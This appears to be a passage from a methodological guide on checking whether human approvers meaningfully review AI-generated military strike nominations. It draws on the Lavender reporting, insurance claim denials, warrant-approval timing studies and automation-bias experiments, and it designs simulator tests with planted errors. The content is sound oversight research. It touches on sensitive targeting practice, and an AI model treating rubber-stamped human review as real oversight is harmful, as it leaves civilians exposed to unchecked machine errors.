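If a command kept four approvers on duty around the clock, they would have a combined 5,760 minutes a day. Deciding 1,000 nominations a day, the lower of the two daily capacity figures reported for Maven, would leave them an average of 5.8 minutes for each. At 5,000 a day, the higher figure, they would have 69 seconds. The staffing here is hypothetical because no public document seems to give the number of approvers in the Iran campaign, but a reviewer would use the real roster.

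Both results are upper limits because they assume approvers do nothing else. If briefings, phone calls and strikes in progress take up half of each shift, the averages fall to 2.9 minutes and 35 seconds. Nominations also arrive unevenly. If 300 of the 1,000 arrive within three hours, the four approvers have an average of 2.4 minutes for each of those. The reviewer should therefore repeat the division for every hour of the day.

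The reviewer can also calculate how many approvers a given number of nominations requires. Suppose a fifth of nominations have civilians nearby and need 15 minutes of an approver's time, while the rest need three. A thousand nominations a day then take 5,400 minutes, which four approvers on duty around the clock can just manage. Five thousand a day take 27,000 minutes and require 19 approvers on duty around the clock. If the command increased nominations fivefold but kept four approvers, the reviewer can ask who made that decision and which checks they expected approvers to drop.

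The reviewer should not use a day's strike count as its decision count. If aircraft hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours but commanders had approved 700 of them weeks earlier, the four approvers made only 300 decisions that day and had an average of 19 minutes for each. If they instead reviewed 1,500 nominations to produce the 1,000 strikes, they had 3.8 minutes for each. The reviewer should count decisions on the date someone made them, and count a signature on a target list as a separate decision for each target. Where the approver relied on earlier checks, as did the general who approved a bunker strike in ten seconds, the analysts' workload matters more than the approver's.

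### An insurer's doctors

At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, workload figures alone would have been enough to raise concern about how doctors reviewed claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, examined internal records of a Cigna system called PxDx, which compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna will pay. If they don't match, the system sends a proposed denial to a doctor. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. According to the records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

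One doctor's monthly scorecards showed 121,000 denials in those two months. The doctor had about 1.15 million seconds in 40 eight-hour working days, which allows an average of at most 9.5 seconds per claim, even with no breaks or other duties. This calculation uses only the number of denials and the working time, so if the count is right, it would hold even if Cigna had measured the 1.2 seconds badly.

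Cigna's scorecards tracked how many PxDx cases each doctor cleared. A reviewer of strikes should ask for anything similar, such as a quota or a ranking of approvers by output, because it would show what superiors rewarded.

Cigna told ProPublica that the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. Patients sued. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge considered health plans that promised a decision by a medical director. He held that Cigna could not reasonably read that promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

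A reviewer can use the ruling's reasoning, but the ruling did not establish the facts, because at that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true. In its formal answer about a month later, Cigna (2025) denied the 1.2-second allegation and denied that PxDx is an algorithm. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, depositions were continuing, and the proposed schedule for arguing whether the case can proceed as a class action ran to March 2027.

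Three of the six patients could not pursue their complaints about PxDx because Cigna submitted a sworn statement that the system had not handled their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Someone who challenges a particular strike could lose in the same way. An average review time of a few seconds shows that a force rushed its approvals in general. To show that it rushed a particular approval, the reviewer needs the timestamps from that strike's file.

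### Time spent on each file

With timestamps, a reviewer can compare the time an approver spent on each package with the minimum time anyone would need to take it in. Suppose the parts that show what a building is and who is inside it come to 600 words, four still images and 90 seconds of drone video. A very fast reader, at 650 words a minute, needs 55 seconds for the text. Five seconds for each image adds 20 seconds, and watching the video at double speed adds 45, for a total of two minutes. If the logs show that an approver decided 400 of 1,000 such packages in less time than that, the approver cannot have taken in the evidence on those 400 from the file. The assumptions should favour the approver, so that the force cannot object that the minimum was based on a slow reader.

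This minimum covers only what the approver did not already know. An officer who heard a 20-minute briefing on a compound in the morning may need only ten seconds with the file in the afternoon. The reviewer therefore has to count time spent in briefings, which will not appear in the logs, and leave out pages that are identical in every package.

The best-documented use of this test is in courts. American police usually need a judge to agree that a sworn statement (affidavit) shows probable cause before they can search a home or phone. Utah's electronic system records to the second when an officer submits an affidavit, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 of these reviews by nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and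 about one in ten took a minute or less.

They then compared the time judges spent on each approved affidavit with its length, assuming reading speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute. (Adults read non-fiction at about 238.) They concluded that judges had skimmed or not fully read at least half of the approved affidavits. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed. The median affidavit had 979 words and the median approval took two minutes and 50 seconds, or about 345 words a minute, which is fast but possible for a lawyer who knows the form.

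The quickest approvals are harder to defend. De Figueiredo and colleagues set aside drink-driving cases and resubmissions and found 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less. The affidavits behind them were about as long as the rest, so their length does not explain the speed. In one case, a judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time no-knock raid based on almost 2,700 words of dense facts. In another, a judge took 39 seconds to authorise police to seize a rose gold iPhone, though the warrant gave neither its owner nor its location. The omission probably did no harm, but anyone who read the warrant should have noticed it.

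Court officials had offered innocent explanations when The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported on an earlier and smaller set of the same data. They said that a judge who has already refused an affidavit needs only to check the correction, and that officers in a large investigation may repeat the same facts in several affidavits. The later study tested both explanations by excluding such cases. The median approval time rose by three seconds without resubmissions and fell slightly without near-identical affidavits. Excluding drink-driving cases, which follow a standard form, raised it by 21 seconds.

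The Utah judiciary still rejects the findings. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026), it says it warned the researchers about errors in the data almost a year before publication, and that its own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. That average is compatible with a median of three minutes. In the study's data, the average was almost 23 minutes, because the clock keeps running when a judge leaves a file open and goes to lunch, and it fell to nine minutes when 17 extreme cases were removed. A force that gives a reviewer its average review time should also have to supply the median and the times for the fastest tenth of reviews.

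Very long review times also distort another of the study's tests. If judges read affidavits in full, longer ones should take longer, yet the correlation between length and time was only 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This kind of correlation is sensitive to extreme values, and one approval in the data lasted 43 hours. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that every ten extra words added about a second. A reviewer of strikes should rank the packages by length and by time and then compare the ranks, because a few forgotten files would have little effect on the result.

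Judges took much longer to refuse warrants than to approve them, with a median of six minutes and 54 seconds for refusals. In principle, refusals could be quicker, since one disqualifying gap is enough to refuse a warrant. Writing down a reason may account for part of the difference. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges expect to approve, and finish quickly if everything looks normal. If approvers of strikes work the same way, they will catch a package that looks odd at first glance but approve one that looks ordinary and is wrong, as the Belgrade package was.

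The biggest limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that nobody knows how long a proper review should take. Fast reviews are not new. In a study published in 1985, observers watched 84 warrant proceedings, most of which took about two and a half minutes or less. The judge who approved the search of Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville, where police shot her dead in 2020, reportedly signed five search warrants in 12 minutes, an average of 2.4 minutes each. That is not far below Utah's median, so a reviewer who looked only for unusually fast decisions would probably have missed that approval.

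Comparing approvers with each other, and one hour with another, doesn't require deciding how long a review should ideally take. Utah's judges take turns on duty, so over the years judges in the same district should receive similar affidavits. Yet some took nine or ten times as long as their fastest colleagues, and approval rates ranged from below 80 percent to nearly 100 percent. If two strike approvers share a queue, and one sends back 12 percent of nominations while the other sends back none, either the first is rejecting sound nominations or the second is approving unsound ones.

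The same method works within a shift. An approver who spends four minutes on each file for the first seven hours, then 50 seconds on each in the last half hour, may be rushing to clear the queue. But some people save simple files for the end, so the reviewer should compare files of similar length on the same kind of target. The logs should also date from before the review began, because approvers who know someone is timing them can leave a file open while they do something else.

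### What a refusal rate can and cannot show

Refusals are better evidence of whether approvers found errors than time logs, which show only whether they could have. Suppose approvers receive 2,000 nominations, of which 200 are wrong, and refuse 20. They caught at most 10 percent of the errors and let at least 180 through. If only 20 nominations were wrong, the same 20 refusals could mean that the checking was perfect. In general, the share of errors caught cannot exceed the number of refusals divided by the number of wrong nominations.

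| Wrong nominations among 2,000 | Highest possible catch rate with 20 refusals | Fewest wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 percent | 0 |
| 50 | 40 percent | 30 |
| 100 | 20 percent | 80 |
| 200 | 10 percent | 180 |
| 400 | 5 percent | 380 |

The true catch rate may be lower than the maximum shown in the table, and it would be zero if every refused nomination was sound. Recorded reasons for refusals narrow the range. If the approver attributed eight of the 20 refusals to a lack of aircraft, only the other 12 can count as catches, and with 200 wrong nominations the maximum catch rate falls to 6 percent.

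A refusal rate therefore means little without an independent estimate of how many nominations were wrong. In insurance, appeals provide some evidence of errors. The chair of a congressional committee wrote, in a letter reported by ProPublica, that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. If the appeals were rightly decided, at least 16 percent of all refusals were wrong, and possibly many more, since most patients never appealed. These were not PxDx denials, for which Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. The people in a targeted building cannot appeal, so a reviewer has to estimate the errors through blind re-review of a sample of nominations.

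The count of refusals also has to include everything the approver sent back. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to approve wiretaps for American intelligence agencies, received about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and refused 11. Critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied that these figures counted only final applications. Government lawyers first submitted drafts, and the government amended or dropped the weak ones after questions from the court's staff. The court kept count for three months that year and found that 24.4 percent of matters changed substantively because of its questions or actions.

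Later statistics required by Congress support Walton on this point. In 2017 the court handled 1,614 applications. It refused 26 outright (fewer than 2 percent), refused 50 in part and modified 391, so it refused or changed 29 percent in total. The figures do not show how important the changes were, and checking whether the facts in the applications were accurate took a separate audit.

For strikes, counting nominations that approvers sent back, as well as those they refused, could change a finding. If 200 nominations were wrong and approvers refused 20, they could have caught at most 10 percent of the wrong ones. If they also returned 60 with questions about the evidence, that maximum would rise to 40 percent. The reviewer should read the questions and count a request for better imagery of the people in a courtyard, but not a request to correct the format of the coordinates.

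What happens after a refusal matters too. Utah's judges approved 90 percent of affidavits on first submission, but police could revise and resubmit the others, and they eventually obtained about 97 percent of the warrants they sought. They submitted one application 17 times. Resubmission is reasonable if the officer has added the missing facts. If staff resubmit a refused nomination unchanged and another approver accepts it, the first approver's refusal had no effect. De Figueiredo and colleagues could not tell which had happened in Utah, because the state agencies they asked did not provide the refused affidavits and appeared to delete them within weeks or months.

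### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer called the human check a "rubber stamp" and recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). Another, whom Common Dreams quotes as B., said that someone had to verify the target "for just a few seconds". According to these accounts, the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

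According to +972, army intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets about two weeks into the war and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. Commanders then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

The Israeli military denies this account. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it says its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. This rule and the officers' description of what they did could both be accurate. The 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their own habits. Logs of when officers opened and approved each target would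 show how long each review took, but Israel has published none.

If the officers are right, the approvals do not reliably catch the system's errors. With an error rate of 10 percent, about 100 of every 1,000 marked people would be wrongly marked. An officer who checks only that the target is male can catch an error only when the wrongly marked person is a woman or girl. If 15 of the 100 were women or girls, the check could catch at most 15 percent of the errors, even if officers did it conscientiously and spent 20 minutes on it.

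The 10 percent error rate is uncertain, because 30 errors in a sample of 300 would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 7 to 14 percent. The test also reportedly measured whether a person belonged to an armed group, and did not cover who else was in the house or whether the expected harm to them was excessive. The rate may also have changed during the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, notes no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

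According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". That is doubtful for a short review, because five minutes on each of 37,000 people comes to about 3,080 hours, or 39 days' work for ten officers on eight-hour shifts. A proper investigation of each person would have taken far longer, and the army may not have had analysts to spare. But if commanders chose not to assign ten officers, they were partly responsible for the shortage of time.

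### Surges, outages and software changes

A reviewer who cannot estimate how many nominations were wrong can still learn something from natural experiments, meaning events that changed the approvers' working conditions but not the quality of the nominations they received.

Suppose approvers receive 400 nominations on quiet days and refuse or return 24 of them, or 6 percent, because they doubt the evidence. On busy days, the same approvers receive 1,000 and refuse or return 15, or 1.5 percent, for the same reason. If the share of wrong nominations was the same on both kinds of day, and the refusals were equally accurate, then the share of wrong nominations that approvers caught fell by three quarters. The reviewer does not need to know how many nominations were wrong, only that the share stayed the same. That assumption can fail on the first day of a war, when many nominations come from folders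 that staff have prepared for years and a low refusal rate may be justified. It is safer to compare nominations of the same kind from the same analysts.

An outage can show how much approvers depend on the software. Suppose the system stops displaying its scores and rankings while 120 nominations are waiting for approval. Analysts had already finished preparing these nominations, so the outage cannot have made them worse. If approvers normally send back 3 percent, they should send back about four. If they send back 14, they had probably been relying on the scores to approve nominations they would have doubted on the evidence alone. The outage itself may instead have made them nervous, which the reviewer can check by seeing whether they also sent back more nominations when other parts of the system failed.

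Software updates allow a similar comparison. If an update raises the displayed confidence score by ten points for the same evidence, and approvals also rise, approvers are following the score. If the force has kept the old version of the software, the reviewer can run it on the new packages to confirm that the evidence was comparable.

Sometimes the reviewer can test sensitivity to the evidence, the hardest of the five criteria to establish, using only logs and without needing a change. Many displays turn a score into a colour, for example green from 80 upwards. Packages that score 79 and 80 have almost the same evidence behind them, so approvers who weigh the evidence should treat them almost alike. If they approve 70 percent of packages that score 78 or 79, and 96 percent of those that score 80 or 81, the colour is strongly influencing their decisions.

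People can spoil such comparisons by adapting to them. De Figueiredo and colleagues considered using shift changes as a natural experiment, since an affidavit submitted just before eight on a Monday morning should resemble one submitted just after. They dropped the idea because the data suggested that police were choosing their judge, and officers said in interviews that they often held an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. Analysts who know which approver asks questions could time their nominations in the same way, and they could also adjust a package until its score reaches 80. The reviewer should therefore first count the nominations on each side of the line. If there are many more at 80 than at 79, the two groups probably differ in more than their colour.

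## Testing whether approvers catch planted errors

Testers can measure how often approvers catch errors by planting known errors among sound nominations. If they plant 60 and the approvers refuse or return 42, the catch rate is 70 percent. Logs can't give this rate, because nobody knows how many nominations in a live queue were wrong. The hard part is making the test enough like the job for the result to show how approvers perform on live nominations.

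### What experiments have found

Psychologists have long given people wrong advice in experiments to see who follows it. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them, under time pressure and with software that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Correct advice made them faster. When the more reliable software was wrong, accuracy suffered more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. That matters for Maven, which displays data and also ranks the weapons that could hit a target. But the sample was small, and the software was much simpler than today's.

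Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each, and then usually saw a recommendation from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. With AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, those with moderate knowledge 25 percent, and those who knew most 16 percent. These rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on advice rather than error. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they got only 53 percent of the practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 50 percent.

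The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which simulated a drone campaign twice, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said, with no time limit, which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

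When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first and from 65 to 41 percent in the second, although participants had heard at the start that the robot could be wrong. They could not check because the symbol was gone. Those who changed their answers had been less sure of them to begin with than those who kept theirs. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures. It is closest to the situation of an approver who has only a summary and cannot open the sources.

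More recent experiments with military participants are less alarming. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the aircraft task in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences. Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI was far more familiar.

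Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of software. They counted it in about 45 percent of the AI trials in both groups, which would make it far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included every easier round with AI advice. Some of the "rejections" may be cases in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, so there was nothing to change.

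The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information closed this gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

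Approvers can distrust software without catching its mistakes. Suppose they accept 80 percent of nominations from analysts and 60 percent of those from software. If they accept the software's sound and wrong nominations at the same 60 percent rate, their scepticism doesn't help them tell the two apart.

The same applies to explanations, which help only if they raise approvals for sound nominations and not for wrong ones. According to the abstract of the Israeli study, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, explanatory features led to more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. But Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review, warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

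In an Australian experiment, labels imitating image-recognition software had no detectable influence on trainee officers' decisions to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and asked them to decide whether to shoot a person who came near friendly troops. Some clips carried labels, and some of those labels were wrong. The trainees could see the person for themselves, and their orders were to fire only on positive identification of hostile intent, which a label on an object does not establish.

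*Turning off your better judgment*, which covers four studies of 1,445 online workers, found that many followed wrong AI advice even when they could see the evidence, on simple image tasks that they could do perfectly alone. They did so partly because they were uncomfortable disagreeing with the AI. Giving approvers access to the evidence therefore doesn't ensure that they use it.

A reviewer also cannot rely on what approvers report about themselves, because people who defer to a machine may not notice that they are doing so. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, none of the participants with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly.

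Across these experiments, the machine's influence ranged from no detectable effect to people reversing their decisions in two thirds of disagreements with it. A reviewer can't apply a figure from that range to a particular command, so the reviewer needs to test that command's own approvers on the software they use at work.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Bad advice was common in most of these experiments, and about half of the recommendations in the aircraft task were wrong. Approvers in a working command will probably see far fewer errors, and people are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

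In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. People who keep finding nothing tend to stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

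Some of those misses happened because people pressed the wrong button. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their answers in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that it persisted in harder searches even when people could make corrections.

Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and they missed 12 percent. They may have done better partly because they knew the second session was a study.

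If approvers respond to rarity in the same way, better software will make their check less effective. Suppose software produces 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and approvers catch 80 of those and miss 20. A new version produces 20 wrong nominations per thousand. If approvers still caught 80 percent, four would get through. If they now catch half, ten get through. That is half as many as before, but approvers now remove ten wrong nominations per thousand instead of 80. If they stopped catching anything, 20 would get through, as many as with the old software.

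Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A catch rate measured on last year's version of a targeting system may therefore overstate how many errors the same approvers would catch with this year's version.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the low-prevalence effect among people who approve strikes. The effect could be smaller for them, because reading a target package is slower and more deliberate than spotting a shape in a scan. To find out, testers could give the same approvers some sessions in which 20 percent of nominations are wrong and others in which 2 percent are. If the approvers catch 85 percent of the errors in the first kind of session and 60 percent in the second, the 60 percent figure is the better estimate of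 how many they catch in their actual work.

### Fictional guns in real bags

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports add artificial ones. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, a message explains that the threat was fictional, and the screener then checks the real bag. If the screener doesn't flag it, a message reports the miss. This gives supervisors a record of catches and misses, and seeing threats more often should help keep screeners alert.

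*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) examined how far these records can be trusted as a measure of one person. It recommended pooling results to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of images that represents the real threats. Images also vary in difficulty. A gun is harder to recognise end-on and underneath a laptop than lying flat in a half-empty bag, so one screener may score worse than another only because the software showed them harder images.

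Projected images test only one part of airport security. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover Department of Homeland Security investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including the screening of passengers. A good score at the X-ray screen would not have revealed a failure at the body scanner.

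Commands should not copy the airports' practice of testing people during live work, because an approver who fails to catch a fictional target in a live queue could cause a bomb to hit a real building. A screener who misses a fictional gun only lets an ordinary bag through. Approvers who know that the live queue contains tests might also dismiss a real warning as a test. Commands should therefore plant nominations only in a simulator or a replay of an old queue, on a system that cannot send orders to weapons.

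### Building a test for targeting

The best tests start with past target packages that independent evidence has shown to be sound. Testers copy a package and change one fact to make the nomination wrong. They then give the original to one approver and the altered copy to another.

| Error | How testers could plant it | What a careful approver could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stale imagery | Replace the newest image with one from three years earlier, with its true date | The date, or a newer image in the archive |
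| Wrong building | Move the coordinates to a similar building 300 metres away | A mismatch between the description and the image |
| Changed use | Choose a warehouse that has become a clinic, and leave the old database entry in place | A new entrance, parked ambulances, or an entry older than the imagery |
| Missing doubt | Leave a report that families have moved in out of the summary | The original report, if the approver opens it |

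Every planted error must be one that an approver could find. Before the test, a few experts should look for each error with no time limit, using only what approvers can open. If they can't find it, the error tests the force's data rather than its approvers. Testers should also ask someone to guess, from formatting alone, which packages were altered. If that person does better than chance, a recent edit date or an odd file name is probably revealing the altered packages.

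Where possible, testers should change the source record and let the targeting software produce the score and summary from it. If they edit only the finished package, the package may show a confidence score that the software would never have given that evidence.

Approvers will know they are using a simulator, but they should not know which nominations are wrong or how many. The command can get their consent to occasional tests in advance, then plant errors in only some routine exercises. Someone outside the unit should keep the list of planted errors so that the staff who run the sessions cannot give hints.

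The test should run at the pace of the busiest hours in the command's own logs, with the phone calls and interruptions approvers normally get. Approvers should also be able to retract an approval as usual, because a mistaken approval retracted ten seconds later might not have led to a strike.

Testers must also decide where in the process to plant errors. Suppose they put 60 errors into the records that analysts work from. The analysts catch 24, the staff who validate targets catch six more, and the approvers catch six of the 30 that reach them. The whole process has caught 60 percent of the errors, but the approvers have caught only 20 percent of those they saw. A command that reported only the first figure would credit its approvers with the analysts' work. Putting errors straight into finished packages tests the approvers but not the earlier checks, so a full review needs both tests.

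Testers can check whether the software is causing approvers to miss errors by hiding its recommendation from half of them. If approvers catch 70 percent of errors with the recommendation and 88 percent without it, the recommendation is probably making them miss errors. Testers would need almost 80 planted errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. Another group could study the evidence and write down a view before seeing the recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a similar delay might reduce overtrust, because it makes people think before they can defer.

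### Sound nominations and unnecessary refusals

The paired packages make it easy to spot approvers who refuse everything. If approvers refuse 42 of the 60 altered packages but only three of the 60 originals, they are responding to the changed facts. If they also refuse 40 of the originals, they are refusing for some other reason, and the 70 percent catch rate is very weak evidence that they noticed the errors.

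An approver can have good reason to refuse a sound nomination. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and commanders often hold back for moral or practical reasons. Testers should therefore ask for a short reason with each refusal, to help them distinguish judgment from error. "Not worth the risk to the houses behind it" may be good judgment, but "wrong building" is an error if the building is the right one.

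Even good approvers will refuse more sound nominations than wrong ones if errors are rare. Suppose a test has 3,000 nominations, 60 of them wrong, and approvers refuse 42 of the wrong ones and 88 of the other 2,940. Those 88 are only 3 percent of the sound nominations but about two thirds of all refusals. The approvers stopped 42 wrong strikes and delayed 88 sound ones, many of which staff could resubmit with better evidence. A commander who looked only at the refusals could still decide that the approvers were too cautious and tell them to refuse less.

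### How many errors to plant

If approvers catch all 59 planted errors in a test, the result supports a true catch rate of at least 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At a true rate of exactly 95 percent, the chance of catching all 59 would be 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent, and at any lower rate it would be smaller. A perfect score on 58 errors falls just short, because the chance is then 5.1 percent.

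If approvers catch 58 of 59 planted errors, the test supports a catch rate of only about 92 percent or more. To support 95 percent despite one miss, the test would need 93 errors. Testers have to fix the number of errors in advance, because the confidence level no longer holds if they can keep adding errors until the result looks good.

If approvers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 57 to 80 percent. That is precise enough to reject a claim that they catch nearly everything, but not to tell whether they miss one error in four or two in five.

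| Result | 95 percent interval for the catch rate | Nominations needed if 2 percent are wrong | Approver time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 48 to 85 percent | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 42 of 60 | 57 to 80 percent | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 140 of 200 | 63 to 76 percent | 10,000 | 500 hours |

The test takes many hours because the planted errors have to be realistically rare. A session with 60 errors and 60 sound nominations would take only six hours of approvers' time, but with half the nominations wrong, approvers would soon learn to expect errors. At a 2 percent error rate, 60 errors require 3,000 nominations, which is three days' worth for a command that handles 1,000 a day. Twelve approvers would each review 250 of them over about 12 and a half hours, which they could spread over several exercises. The sessions should not follow training in which errors were frequent,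 because Wolfe's group found that people caught more rare search targets after a short burst of common ones with feedback.

The intervals in the table assume that each answer is independent, but one approver may miss nearly every error and another none. If only four approvers took the test, with 15 errors each, and their abilities differed moderately, the 60 answers might carry as much information as 25 independent ones. The interval around 70 percent would then run from about 50 to 84 percent. Testing 12 approvers with five errors each is better, though five errors are far too few to judge any one approver.

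The overall rate can also hide a seriously low catch rate for one type of error. Suppose the 60 errors comprised 20 cases each of stale imagery, wrong buildings and changes of use, and approvers caught 18, 16 and 8 respectively. They caught 70 percent overall but only 40 percent of the changes of use. If seven in ten of the command's real errors are changes of use, two in ten are wrong buildings and one in ten is stale imagery, the expected catch rate in practice is about 53 percent. Testers should therefore report the rate for each type and, if they can estimate how often each type occurs in real nominations, weight the total accordingly.

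### Would approvers do the same in combat?

People tend to try harder when they know they are being tested. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) examined 13 laboratories that tested urine for methadone clinics. The researchers sent some samples openly as tests and disguised others as patients' samples. The laboratories did worse on the disguised samples, and the researchers concluded that staff took more care with samples they knew were tests.

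Approvers in a simulator know someone may be scoring them, so the test will probably overstate their catch rate, and a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. Approvers who catch 40 percent of errors in the simulator are unlikely to catch 90 percent at work. If they catch 95 percent, the reviewer should compare the test's logs with the live ones. If they averaged four minutes on each package in the simulator but 50 seconds on similar packages during operations, the test result doesn't show how well they catch errors at work. The comparison can also reveal the opposite problem, since some people will hurry through an exercise they consider pointless.

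A command whose approvers do poorly on the test could argue that they take more care when lives are at stake, and some evidence supports this. The online workers in *Turning off your better judgment* followed wrong advice less often when they thought their decisions had a large real-life impact. The Israeli participants were most wary of software when the expected collateral damage was high. Even in Holbrook's simulation, people were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy".

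But combat also adds fear, exhaustion and pressure from superiors. Refusing a strike also carries a risk that it doesn't in an exercise, because a missile launcher that an approver spares may fire on friendly troops that night. The crew of the *Vincennes* made their mistake under that kind of pressure. Overall, real stakes could make approvers better or worse at catching errors, and none of these experiments measured the effect in combat.

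Testers can get some idea of whether approvers are more or less cautious in the simulator than in operations by including real nominations from an old queue. If the command's approvers refused 2 percent of these during operations, and approvers in the simulator refuse 9 percent of the same ones, people are more cautious in the test. The simulator would then overstate the real catch rate, whatever the command believes about the effect of real stakes. Testers should give each nomination to someone who did not handle it the first time, so that no one remembers the case.

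The hardest objection is that a test can contain only the failures somebody thought of. If approvers catch 59 of 59 planted cases of stale imagery, wrong buildings and buildings whose use has changed, the result supports only the claim that they catch at least 95 percent of errors like these. It does not show how they would handle a language model that merged reports on two men with the same name.

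Testers can widen the range of errors by taking some from the force's own civilian harm files and the software's fault reports, and by asking people outside the command to invent others. They should also investigate every refusal of a nomination they had thought was sound. If five of the 88 refusals turn out to be right, the approvers have found five errors that the testers missed, and the testers should include versions of those errors in the next test.

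## Re-deciding past approvals and questioning approvers

Reviewers can look for mistakes in authorised strikes through blind re-review, whereas planted errors test approvers on invented mistakes. Independent experts decide a sample of past nominations again without knowing the original decision or the outcome. Reviewers can then estimate how many approvals the evidence did not support.

### Hiding the outcome

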